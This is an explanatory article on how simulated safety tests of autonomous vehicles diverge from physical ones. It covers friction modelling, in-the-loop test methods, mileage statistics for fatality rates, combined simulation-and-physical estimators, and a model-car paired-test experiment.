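# The reality gap between simulation and physical deployment in the safety certification of autonomous systems

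## What is the reality gap, and what does certifying an autonomous system involve?

The reality gap is the difference between a machine's results in a simulated test and the results it would produce in the corresponding physical test. It matters most for autonomous systems, which are machines, such as self-driving cars and drones, that sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without a person controlling each movement. Developers do much of the safety testing of these machines in simulation and submit the results to the authorities that decide whether the machines may operate, but a simulator contains only what its makers have modelled.

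An emergency-braking test shows how the gap can arise. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and its software applies the brakes fully 30 metres before a stationary obstacle. On a level road, the braking distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. This formula applies when the brakes use all of the tyres' available grip. It leaves out the response time of hydraulic brakes, which *Experimental Investigation and Performance Evaluation of Automated Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems* (2025) gives as 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. With a μ of 0.8, typical of dry asphalt, the car stops in about 18 metres and passes the test.

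The tester now switches on rain in the simulator. The road turns dark and glossy, but the car still stops in 18 metres and passes again. On a real wet track, the grip may be only half as good. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a study of safety margins for automated driving, used a μ of 0.4 for wet roads. At that value, the car needs about 35 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at more than 20 km/h.

The car and its test are an illustration, but the fault in the simulator is documented. In an older release of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, changing the weather alters the camera images but not the physics, according to the manual page *1st. World and client*. A tester who wants a slippery road in CARLA has to lower the friction separately. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten driving simulators and found that only one, their own, sets tyre friction from the rainfall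 and the type of road surface.

In *EViDS*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how this omission arose. Makers of driving simulators have concentrated on scenery and sensors and kept the vehicle model simple, while the tools that chassis engineers use model tyres closely but lack realistic surroundings. Their platform couples one tool of each kind. At every step of the motion calculation, it looks up the friction of the virtual road beneath each of the four wheels and passes the values to the vehicle model, so a slippery patch affects each wheel as that wheel reaches it. The simulator that Zhu and colleagues built cannot represent a single wet patch, because it gives all the road in a simulated world the same friction.

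### Certification and the assurance case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The driving task includes steering, braking and watching for hazards, but not choosing the destination. The ODD is the conditions the makers designed the system to work in, such as the weather, area, time of day, type of road and traffic. A drone's equivalent might include wind speeds and altitudes.

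This domain determines what a failed test means. If the car's domain includes rain, the collision on the wet track counts directly against the claim that the car is safe. If the makers have excluded wet roads, that claim can still hold, but the car must then recognise a wet road and respond safely, an ability that needs separate tests.

Certification is a decision by an authority or other responsible body, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In many countries, road vehicles are certified through type approval, in which the authority approves a design and the manufacturer may then build many vehicles to it. "Safe enough" allows for some residual risk, which remains after mitigation and which someone knowingly accepts. Under the European rules, the risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

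No test team can physically stage every situation that a certification decision covers. This is the main reason to use a virtual test environment, the full set of simulation tools and models with which developers test a system. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guidance document from the European Commission's research service, notes that testers can repeat a simulated test exactly, run it faster than real time and rehearse a near-collision without endangering anyone, all at lower cost. However, the simulator cannot support certification without sound proof that simulated evidence is a suitable replacement for real tests, according to the guidance. A credibility assessment is the structured check of whether a simulator is accurate and suitable enough for a particular safety claim.

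Developers bring their evidence together in an assurance case, also called a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. For the braking example, the claim might be that the car stops short of any stationary obstacle it detects at 30 metres, at speeds up to 60 km/h, in all the weather of its domain. The evidence is a set of simulated braking runs. To connect the evidence to the claim, the argument has to show that the simulator reproduces braking accurately in each kind of weather.

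A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, evidence or reasoning in an assurance case. For example, an assessor could record that the simulator gives wet roads the same grip as dry ones. Braking tests on a wet track would address this doubt directly, whereas another thousand simulated runs with the same friction value would not reduce it.

### Six places where a simulation can depart from reality

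*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap and divides a driving test set-up into six components, any of which can be real while the others are simulated. The departures from reality listed below are illustrative.

- Scenario: the fixed features of the road and the environmental conditions. The simulated road may lack the worn lane markings of the real one.
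- Actors: other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, together with their behaviour. Simulated drivers may give way more reliably than human ones.
- Perception: the sensors and the observations that they deliver. A simulated camera image may be free of glare and noise.
- Localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state. A simulator can supply the exact position, while a real satellite receiver may drift or lose its signal.
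- Actuation: steering, brakes and throttle, and the way the vehicle moves in response. Simulated brakes may bite at once.
- Control hardware: the on-board computer and the driving software that runs on it. A powerful workstation may finish a calculation sooner than the unit in the car.

Planning and decision-making are absent from the list because they belong to the system under test.

One physical cause can affect several components at once. Rain is part of the scenario, but it also reduces grip, degrades sensor readings and, as Zhu and colleagues note from earlier traffic studies, makes human drivers more likely to slow down. A simulation that changes only the camera image leaves out rain's effects on grip, other sensors and drivers' behavior.

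Researchers have covered the components unevenly. Of the 235 studies, 84 concern perception alone and 21 concern actuation alone. None focuses mainly on localization, although seven include estimating the vehicle's position among their specific targets.

An earlier paper, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), traces how such differences combine. Simulated sensors that differ from real ones create a perception gap, and simulated vehicle motion that differs from real motion creates an actuation gap. Both contribute to a behaviour gap, in which the driving system acts differently in simulation and on the road. A certifier cares chiefly about behaviour, because the vehicle passes or fails on how it behaves. The 2026 review cautions that making one component more realistic does not by itself establish that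 the system will behave the same way in both settings, or that simulated and physical tests will give the same verdict.

### The ladder of test methods

Testers use a series of methods between fully simulated tests and drives on public roads, replacing simulated components with real ones. Several of these methods have "in the loop" in their names, which refers to feedback. In a closed-loop test, the simulated world responds to the system's actions, so when the car brakes, the next camera image shows the obstacle approaching more slowly. In an open-loop test, the system receives a fixed recording that its actions cannot change, so a braking test must be closed-loop.

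Testing starts with model-in-the-loop testing, in which the driving logic and its surroundings are both computational models, and engineers can try out algorithms quickly on ordinary computers. Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the model of the driving logic with the real driving software, or code very close to it. The software still runs on an ordinary computer and drives a simulated vehicle through a simulated world.

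Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds the final electronics for part of the vehicle, such as the brake control unit. The unit runs its final software while a simulator supplies its inputs and receives its outputs, so timing and connection problems can now appear.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a complete car moves on a track or test bed while its software responds to virtual surroundings. The car may brake for a pedestrian who exists only in the simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) did this with a small model car. A tracking system measured the car's position, the simulator moved a virtual copy to the same place, and the driving software received the simulated view from there. The sensor data in such tests are usually synthetic. Mixed-reality testing is a variant that keeps the real sensor data and inserts virtual objects into the camera images or laser measurements.

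On a closed track, the vehicle, its sensors and the road are real. Other road users are usually dummies, and testers can also feed artificial signals to the sensors. On public roads everything is real, but testers no longer control what happens.

The table gives the usual arrangement at each step.

| Test method | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | Control hardware and software |
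|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real software on an ordinary computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, unless the part under test is an actuator | Real for the part under test |
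| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real ground, virtual surroundings | Simulated | Usually simulated | Usually real | Real | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with virtual additions | Real or virtual | Real data with virtual objects inserted | Usually real | Real | Real |
| Closed track | Real but staged | Dummies or artificial signals | Real | Real | Real | Real |
| Public road | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real |

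Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) caution that the "in-the-loop" names do not specify which components are real, as the braking example shows. A vehicle-in-the-loop test uses real brakes and tyres. If the test team runs it on a dry track and adds the rain virtually, the tyres still grip dry asphalt and the car still passes. The error appears only when the ground under the car is wet. An assurance case that cites "vehicle-in-the-loop results" therefore needs to state whether each component was real.

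### False confidence and false alarms

A paired test runs the same scenario in simulation and in reality so that testers can compare the results. The results can disagree through false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, or through a false alarm, where it fails only in simulation.

The braking example can produce either error. If the simulated μ is 0.8 and the track's is 0.4, the result is false confidence. The opposite error occurs if a cautious tester enters 0.4 and the wet track has a μ of 0.7. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict driving scenes, gives this figure for wet asphalt. The simulator then reports a collision, although the real car would stop in about 20 metres.

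For a certifier, false confidence is a more serious error than a false alarm. After a false alarm, engineers examine the failure, perhaps repeat it on a track, and find that the simulator was wrong. They have wasted effort on a fault that the vehicle does not have. Passes are not investigated, so a mistaken one enters the assurance case as supporting evidence, and the first sign of the mistake may be a crash. Development usually makes this worse, because engineers correct whatever fails in simulation and move on from whatever passes. By the time they apply for certification, most of the simulated results are passes, and the simulator's remaining errors are likely to be among them.

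False alarms still do harm. A team that has traced several failures to simulator faults may dismiss the next one, even if it is genuine. The team may also adjust the driving software to suit a simulator fault and make the vehicle perform worse on real roads.

One possible response is to make the simulator deliberately harsher than reality, accepting more false alarms in return for less false confidence. This is straightforward for friction, since less grip always lengthens a stop. For many other quantities, neither a higher nor a lower value is always more dangerous. A pedestrian who walks faster, for example, reaches the car's path sooner but also leaves it sooner, so the more dangerous speed depends on the timing. How often false alarms and false confidence occur in practice has to be measured, and this can't be done with simulated runs alone.

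### Low fidelity and flakiness

Fidelity is how accurately a model represents selected properties of the real thing. A low-fidelity model can still produce the right verdict. The braking formula treats the car as a single point and ignores air resistance and suspension, but with the right friction value it predicts the collision on the wet track, while a photorealistic simulator with the wrong value does not.

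How much fidelity a test needs depends on its purpose. *2.7 Using simulation*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, gives the example of simulated sensing, which must match the raw data from real sensors in detail and model environmental effects accurately, but can do without a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. A braking test needs that detailed model of movement, but much less detail in the simulated sensor data.

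Engineers check a simulator in two ways. Verification checks whether it meets its own specification, and validation measures how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. CARLA's manual describes rain that changes only the picture, so a simulator that behaves this way can pass verification, but it would fail validation for any claim about braking on wet roads.

Flakiness is a separate problem in which repeated runs of the same simulated test give different outcomes, for instance because parts of the program ran in a slightly different order. A simulator without flakiness can still be wrong, as when it gives 18 metres for the wet road on every run. Some variation between runs is deliberate, since many traffic models include random elements so that testers can explore a range of behaviour.

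Flakiness, where the same test gives different results from run to run, makes the reality gap harder to measure. If the simulated car stops in time in seven runs out of ten and the real car, tested once, hits the obstacle, the comparison doesn't show whether the simulation matches reality. Physical results also vary, because the track dries and the tyres warm up between runs. A useful paired test therefore needs repeated runs both in simulation and with the real car.

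## Can simulated miles replace real ones in a safety estimate?

A paired test compares one scenario at a time, but a certification decision covers every mile a vehicle will drive. Safety researchers therefore estimate a rate, such as deaths per 100 million miles, and rarer events require more driving to estimate. Simulation can supply almost any distance cheaply. Whether those miles can replace real ones depends on how much distance the estimate needs and which errors the extra distance removes.

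### The distance that a clean record has to cover

Suppose a vehicle has a small probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, and failures in different miles are independent. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester has to drive so far that a vehicle with a rate of p would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

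n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

A claim of less than one failure per million miles therefore takes about three million failure-free miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the engineering press, they took the human rate to be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula then gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need twelve and a half years to drive that far, and at the time no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that autonomous vehicles were safe before consumers used them.

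The human fatality rate has hardly changed since then. In *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate the formula gives 272 million miles. A full-year figure is the right one because the rate varies with the season. In 2014, for example, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

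The fleets have changed far more. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It adds about 50 million every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The total had passed 300 million by late October, according to Fraga's *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (2026). At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet, the largest driverless one in the United States, covers RAND's distance in under a year and a half.

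### What 300 million real miles have shown

The formula assumes a record with no failures, but Waymo's record includes at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car struck the rider and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A fair comparison has to count this death even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong, because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

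One failure raises the required distance, because the probability of zero or one failure must now fall to 5%. Setting e^(−pn)(1 + pn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 4.74/p, or about 431 million miles at the 2025 rate. Waymo would reach that total around the spring of 2027. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes, because the normal distribution that earlier studies used is inaccurate for such small counts.

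The human benchmark is also imprecise. Waymo's comparisons cover city streets but not freeways, and the company advises against using a national average because crash rates vary widely by location. The national rate also counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Such mismatches can be large. Waymo calculates that in 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo says it has still not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison with local benchmarks on deaths alone.

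For more common kinds of harm, real miles are already enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo now drives that far in less than a month. Its rate is 0.01 per million miles, which is 95% lower. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury is 82% lower, and it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human benchmark rate. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion covered injuries as well as deaths. For injuries, it no longer holds for a fleet of this size, although the fleet reached the necessary mileage only after release.

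Showing that a vehicle is modestly safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate is 20% below the human one, the estimate has to be precise enough to distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from 1.09. With a normal approximation and a one-sided 95% test, that takes about 5 billion miles, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* attributes to RAND. Models from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and the carmaker Volvo also gave estimates in the billions of miles. At 200 million miles a year, driving 5 billion miles would take 25 years, and the estimate would be based on the deaths of about 43 people in crashes during that time.

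### The case for simulation

Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective validation. Before a new software release carries passengers, the company uses a separate safety case to decide whether it is ready. Physical mileage is weakest as evidence for that decision, because it accumulates on software that later releases replace. Waymo's published results pool the miles from all releases, since splitting them by release would leave too few for each comparison.

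Suppose a developer changed its software every quarter and drove 50 million miles on each version without a death. Solving the formula for the death rate gives an upper limit of 3/n, which is 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Those miles alone wouldn't rule out the possibility that the new version was much worse than a human driver. Engineers may have good reasons to think that most of the earlier evidence still applies after a small change, but they have to argue for this, because the mileage can't establish it. A simulator can rerun every stored scenario on the new version before anyone rides in it.

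Another reason to use simulation is that real-world testing can be dangerous. In *Twins, pyramids and environments*, Wright, Khatry and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory observe that many of the situations most likely to cause an accident don't occur in typical driving and could kill people if testers recreated them. These situations are rare for any one car, but with so many vehicles on the road they will still happen. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that testing on public roads also exposes other road users to the failures that testers hope to find.

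Simulation can also test software in fatal crashes that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. No physical test could repeat those crashes with real people in them. The result depends on how well the reconstruction represents the other driver's reactions and the grip of the road.

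A closed track removes most of the danger while keeping the physics real, but the tests are few and the conditions are controlled. Road markings are fresh, the dummies move on schedule, and testing usually stops in bad weather. The zero-failure formula applies here too, with runs in place of miles. Sixty runs without a failure show only that the vehicle fails in fewer than about 5% of such runs. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 runs without a failure. At one run every ten minutes for eight hours a day, testing a single scenario would take two and a half years of working days.

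There is a strong case for using simulation, but Wright and colleagues set a demanding condition. The virtual environment has to include anything that might affect the result of a real-world test. For example, if rain scatters a laser sensor's light, the simulator needs to model the scattering. If the vehicle has radar, important objects need realistic radar reflections.

### Searching for rare failures faster

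Even in simulation, driving through ordinary traffic is an inefficient way to estimate a failure rate, because failures are rare. If a failure has probability p per run, the relative error of the estimate after N runs is about 1/√(pN), so reducing the error to 10% takes around 100 observed failures. For a crash that occurs once in a million encounters with other vehicles, that means simulating about 100 million encounters.

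Importance sampling can shorten the search by making dangerous situations more common in the test than in real traffic. To correct for this, the tester weights each run by the probability of its situation in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose other cars cut in sharply in one of every 100,000 encounters. The vehicle under test crashes in a tenth of those cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million encounters. The tester makes half of all simulated encounters sharp cut-ins. That is 50,000 times their real frequency, so each crash gets a weight of 1/50,000. In 2,000 runs there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, which gives a weighted estimate of 100 × (1/50,000) ÷ 2,000, or one crash per million encounters. This estimate is accurate to about 10%. Reaching the same accuracy with cut-ins at their real frequency would take about 100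 million encounters.

In real traffic it is much harder to choose what to exaggerate, because several vehicles can each do many things at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used recordings of natural driving to train a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should make a hostile manoeuvre and which one. Most moments in the recordings have no bearing on safety and obscure the learning signal, so the researchers cut them from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. They then ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests with a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track. The method sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

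The weights keep such an estimate unbiased only relative to the traffic model that supplies the natural probabilities. If sharp cut-ins in the vehicle's home city are twice as common as the model assumes, the true crash rate is two per million, but the accelerated test will still return one per million. A subtler problem arises when the vehicle has a weakness that the tester did not think to exaggerate. Runs that reveal it will be very rare but have very large weights. Most test campaigns will miss it, and their calculated error will be misleadingly small.

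### Sampling error and model error

Two kinds of error are at work in these examples. Sampling error comes from having observed a limited number of runs, and it shrinks as the number grows. Model error is the difference between the simulator's true average and the real world's, and it stays the same however many runs there are. For an estimate from N independent simulated runs, the expected squared error is

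(model error)² + (variance of one run)/N

Importance sampling and faster computers reduce only the second term.

A car might fail once per 10 million miles in a simulator that omits one condition, such as low sun on a wet road. If that condition makes up 0.1% of real miles and the car fails once every 10,000 miles in it, the omitted failures add 0.001 × 1/10,000, or one more failure per 10 million miles. The true rate is then 2 failures per 10 million miles, double the simulated rate. The table shows the results a developer would typically get from longer and longer simulations.

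| Simulated miles | Failures observed | Estimated failures per 10 million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 1.0 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 100 million | 10 | 1.0 | 0.48 to 1.84 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1.0 | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

After 10 million miles, the interval is wide and includes the true value. By 100 million, it excludes the true value, and every further mile makes the wrong estimate look more certain. A clean record has the same problem. If a developer simulated 272 million miles without a death, the zero-failure formula would give 95% confidence, but only about the simulated car in the simulated world.

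Real driving would expose the problem, but how quickly depends on whether anyone suspects it. If engineers know that the simulator omits low sun on a wet road, about 30,000 miles in that condition give them a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If nobody has thought of it, the fleet would need 30 million miles of unselected driving to include the same 30,000. By then it would also have had about three failures of the kind the simulator predicts, and someone would have to notice that the low-sun failures were different. Unselected real miles are slow and expensive to collect, but they include conditions that nobody has listed, which no simulator can include.

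### An estimate that uses both

A developer with a large simulation budget and a small number of physical tests can combine them. Let S be the result of a simulated run and R the result of the corresponding physical one, each scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The developer runs N simulations and, separately, n paired tests. The combined estimate of the real failure rate is

(mean of S over the N simulated runs) + (mean of R − S over the n paired tests)

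The first part is precise but may be biased. The second part estimates the bias and removes it. If the paired tests are a random sample of the same situations as the simulations, the sum is correct on average, however poor the simulator is. When the two sets of runs are independent, the variance is

(variance of S)/N + (variance of R − S)/n

Suppose the car fails in 10% of simulated runs. In 100 paired tests, it passes in simulation but fails in reality four times, and the other 96 results match. The mean difference is 0.04, so the combined estimate is a 14% failure rate. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.2, so the paired tests alone contribute a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. Adding simulated runs barely changes the total standard error.

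| Simulated runs (N) | Paired tests (n) | Standard error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.010 |

Beyond about a thousand simulated runs, only more physical tests help, and halving the error takes four times as many of them.

The simulator still replaced roughly two-thirds of the physical tests the team would otherwise have needed. With 100 physical tests and no simulation, a 14% failure rate would have a standard error of 0.035, and reducing that to 0.02 by physical testing alone would take about 300 tests. This benefit depends on the real and simulated cars failing in the same situations. If their failures were unrelated, the standard error would be 0.046, and the team would have gotten a better estimate from the 100 physical tests alone.

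Statisticians can guard against that loss by multiplying both simulated terms by a factor based on the correlation between real and simulated results, ρ. The simulated result then serves as a control variate, a measurement that is easy to obtain and explains part of the variation in one that is harder to obtain. With unlimited simulation and the best factor, the variance equals that of physical testing alone multiplied by (1 − ρ²). For the same precision, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the number of physical tests needed by nearly two-thirds, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

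### Where the combined estimate breaks down

An error of 0.02 is small enough for estimating how often a car brakes too late in a cut-in, but far too large for estimating a death rate of about one in 100 million miles. The formula can also understate the error. Suppose false confidence occurs in one test in 10,000. A hundred paired tests will almost certainly contain no disagreement, so the measured standard deviation of the difference will be zero, and the formula will return a correction of zero with no error. The zero-failure formula gives a more realistic result, since it shows that 100 agreements in 100 tests are consistent with a disagreement rate of up to 3%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 paired tests without a disagreement.

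The combined estimate therefore works best for failures that are fairly common within a well-defined type of situation. Analysts can multiply each such estimate by how often that type of situation occurs in real driving data. They then do not need to observe fatal crashes directly, but they must assume that the list of situations is complete.

The estimate also assumes that the paired tests represent deployment. If a team runs all its paired tests on dry days, it will measure the simulator's error on dry roads, and the formula will apply the same correction to rain. Choosing tests at random only partly solves this when conditions are rare. If a condition makes up 0.1% of driving, a random sample of 100 tests has a 90% chance of missing it. The team can include more of the rare conditions and weight the results, as in importance sampling, if it knows what those conditions are and how common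 they are. Large real-world records have the same limitation. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its record nor its human benchmark covers snow.

Track tests may also be unrepresentative, because the team chooses scenarios it can stage safely. A simulator may be accurate for those and much less accurate for a high-speed collision at night. The team would then estimate the correction from mild cases and apply it to severe ones, where nobody has measured the simulator's error.

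### Methods that bound the gap

Some researchers put an upper limit on the gap instead of estimating its average. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares a robot's real behaviour with a model's predictions in randomly chosen trials and takes the largest difference as the limit. The reasoning is the same as for the zero-failure formula. If more than 5% of all trials would exceed some difference, the chance that 59 random trials all stay below it is under 0.95⁵⁹, which is less than 5%. So, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of future trials will exceed the largest of 59 measured differences.

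The researchers then added disturbances of up to that size to the model and checked the robot's controller against the disturbed model. They demonstrated the procedure on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The procedure appeals to certifiers because an inaccurate simulator produces a large bound, which makes the simulated test harder to pass. The guarantee holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and a 5% chance of exceeding the bound is high for a passenger vehicle.

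The combined estimator is closely related to the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023). That method uses a machine-learning model to predict many unmeasured results and a small set of real measurements to correct the model's bias. Its confidence intervals are valid even if the predictions are poor, although they are then wide. Replacing the machine-learning model with a simulator gives the combined estimator.

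In *Leveraging Correlation Across Test Platforms for Variance-Reduced Metric Estimation* (2025), Luo, Yang and colleagues used simulator results as control variates to reduce the variance of estimates from real tests. They proved that the variance falls as the correlation between simulated and real results rises. In examples from automated driving and a four-legged robot, they needed fewer real tests for the same confidence.

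*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, applied prediction-powered inference to robot arms handling objects. It used confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples, which matters when a team can run only a few dozen physical trials. Simulation reduced the physical testing needed by 20 to 25%. In the control-variate formula, that saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between simulated and real results. The saving for road vehicles may be larger or smaller, depending on how often simulated results match those on the physical vehicle.

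## How often do simulated test results hold on a physical vehicle?

No general figure exists for how often simulated results hold on a physical vehicle. Few research teams have run the same tests in both settings and counted how often the pass/fail results disagreed, and their counts vary with the vehicle, the driving software and the scenarios. In one of the most detailed experiments, which used a model car, the fully simulated version reproduced none of the physical car's seven failures and failed five times where the physical car passed.

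A certifier can learn more from the rates of false confidence (the share of simulated passes that fail on the physical vehicle) and false alarms (the share of simulated failures that pass on it) than from the overall percentage of matching verdicts. If most scenarios in a test set are easy, the simulated and physical vehicles both pass them, and the verdicts match even if the simulator is poor. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired tests that report the full table of passes and failures, from which both rates can be calculated. They also want routine scenarios separated from those close to the pass/fail limit, where a small error in the simulator can change the verdict.

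### Early experiments

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated scenarios with a full-size automated car on an industrial test track. They began with a formal description of each scenario and of the safety property the car had to satisfy. Software generated many concrete cases from the description and simulated them, and the team then chose some to run on the track. They concluded that simulation can be effective at finding cases worth running on a track, and that the gap between simulation and track can be evaluated systematically.

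Using a simulator to choose physical tests is less ambitious than using it to replace them. Suppose that only half of the simulated failures recur on the track, while randomly chosen track tests almost never produce a failure. The simulator would still save the team a great deal of track time in finding real failures.

Other researchers used model cars, which can crash without hurting anyone. One experiment in the 2026 review tested the same lane-keeping software on a small physical car and on its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. Failures only partly carried over from the simulation to the physical car. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, earlier studies like this mostly showed that a gap existed but did not isolate its causes or compare how well different test methods reduce it. They designed their 2025 experiment to do both.

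### The same test in four settings

The vehicle was a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, with a camera and a light-based depth sensor with a range of up to 5 metres. It drove around indoor tracks while a motion-capture system recorded its position to within a millimetre. The researchers ran each test with the real car, then repeated it as software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests.

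The tests covered two driving systems. The camera system was a single neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that turned images directly into driving commands. The depth-sensor system used separate stages to group the sensor's points into obstacles, plan a path around them and follow it.

In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections of the track, in clear view. In the hard one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. In the third, the car drove in a different room, with a new track layout, a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table shows the number of failures.

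| Driving system and scenario | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
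| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

In software-in-the-loop testing, the simulated car failed 5 of 29 tests and the real car failed 7, but no test failed on both. All five simulated failures were therefore false alarms, and 7 of the 24 simulated passes (29%) gave false confidence. A team that compared only the totals might miss this and conclude that its simulator was slightly optimistic. The combined estimate from the previous section depends on the two cars failing in the same situations, so with these results it would have been less precise than an estimate from the physical runs alone.

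Vehicle-in-the-loop testing did only slightly better. The camera system still failed every hard run that the real car passed. The depth-sensor system failed twice, but it hit a different obstacle from the real car and left the lane in a different place. Mixed reality matched the real car's count in every row, and its collisions happened at the same location.

The number of runs was small, and the evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. If the true failure rates were equal, the camera system's five failures against none in the hard scenario would occur less than 1% of the time, and the depth-sensor system's four failures in eight runs against none in eight would occur about 8% of the time. The matches are weaker evidence still, because five passes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. In the easy and hard scenarios, the counts also depend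 on when the team stopped testing, because it repeated each test with the real car until it had at least four successful runs.

### Why the results differed

The researchers used the Fréchet distance to measure how differently the cars drove. If a point moves along each of two paths without turning back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest string that could join the points all the way, with their speeds chosen to keep the string short. For the camera system in the hard scenario, the distance between the simulated and real paths was 3.25 metres, on a track about 4 metres across. In mixed reality the distance was 0.30 metres.

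To find the cause, the team ran 95 movement tests in which the real and simulated cars received identical commands or followed the same set path. At a fixed throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one. Its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres on left turns, but only 0.16 metres smaller on right turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator's makers calibrated it on right turns and missed an asymmetry in the real steering. The simulated car's stopping distance was also 12% shorter, which could make the real car seem safer than it is.

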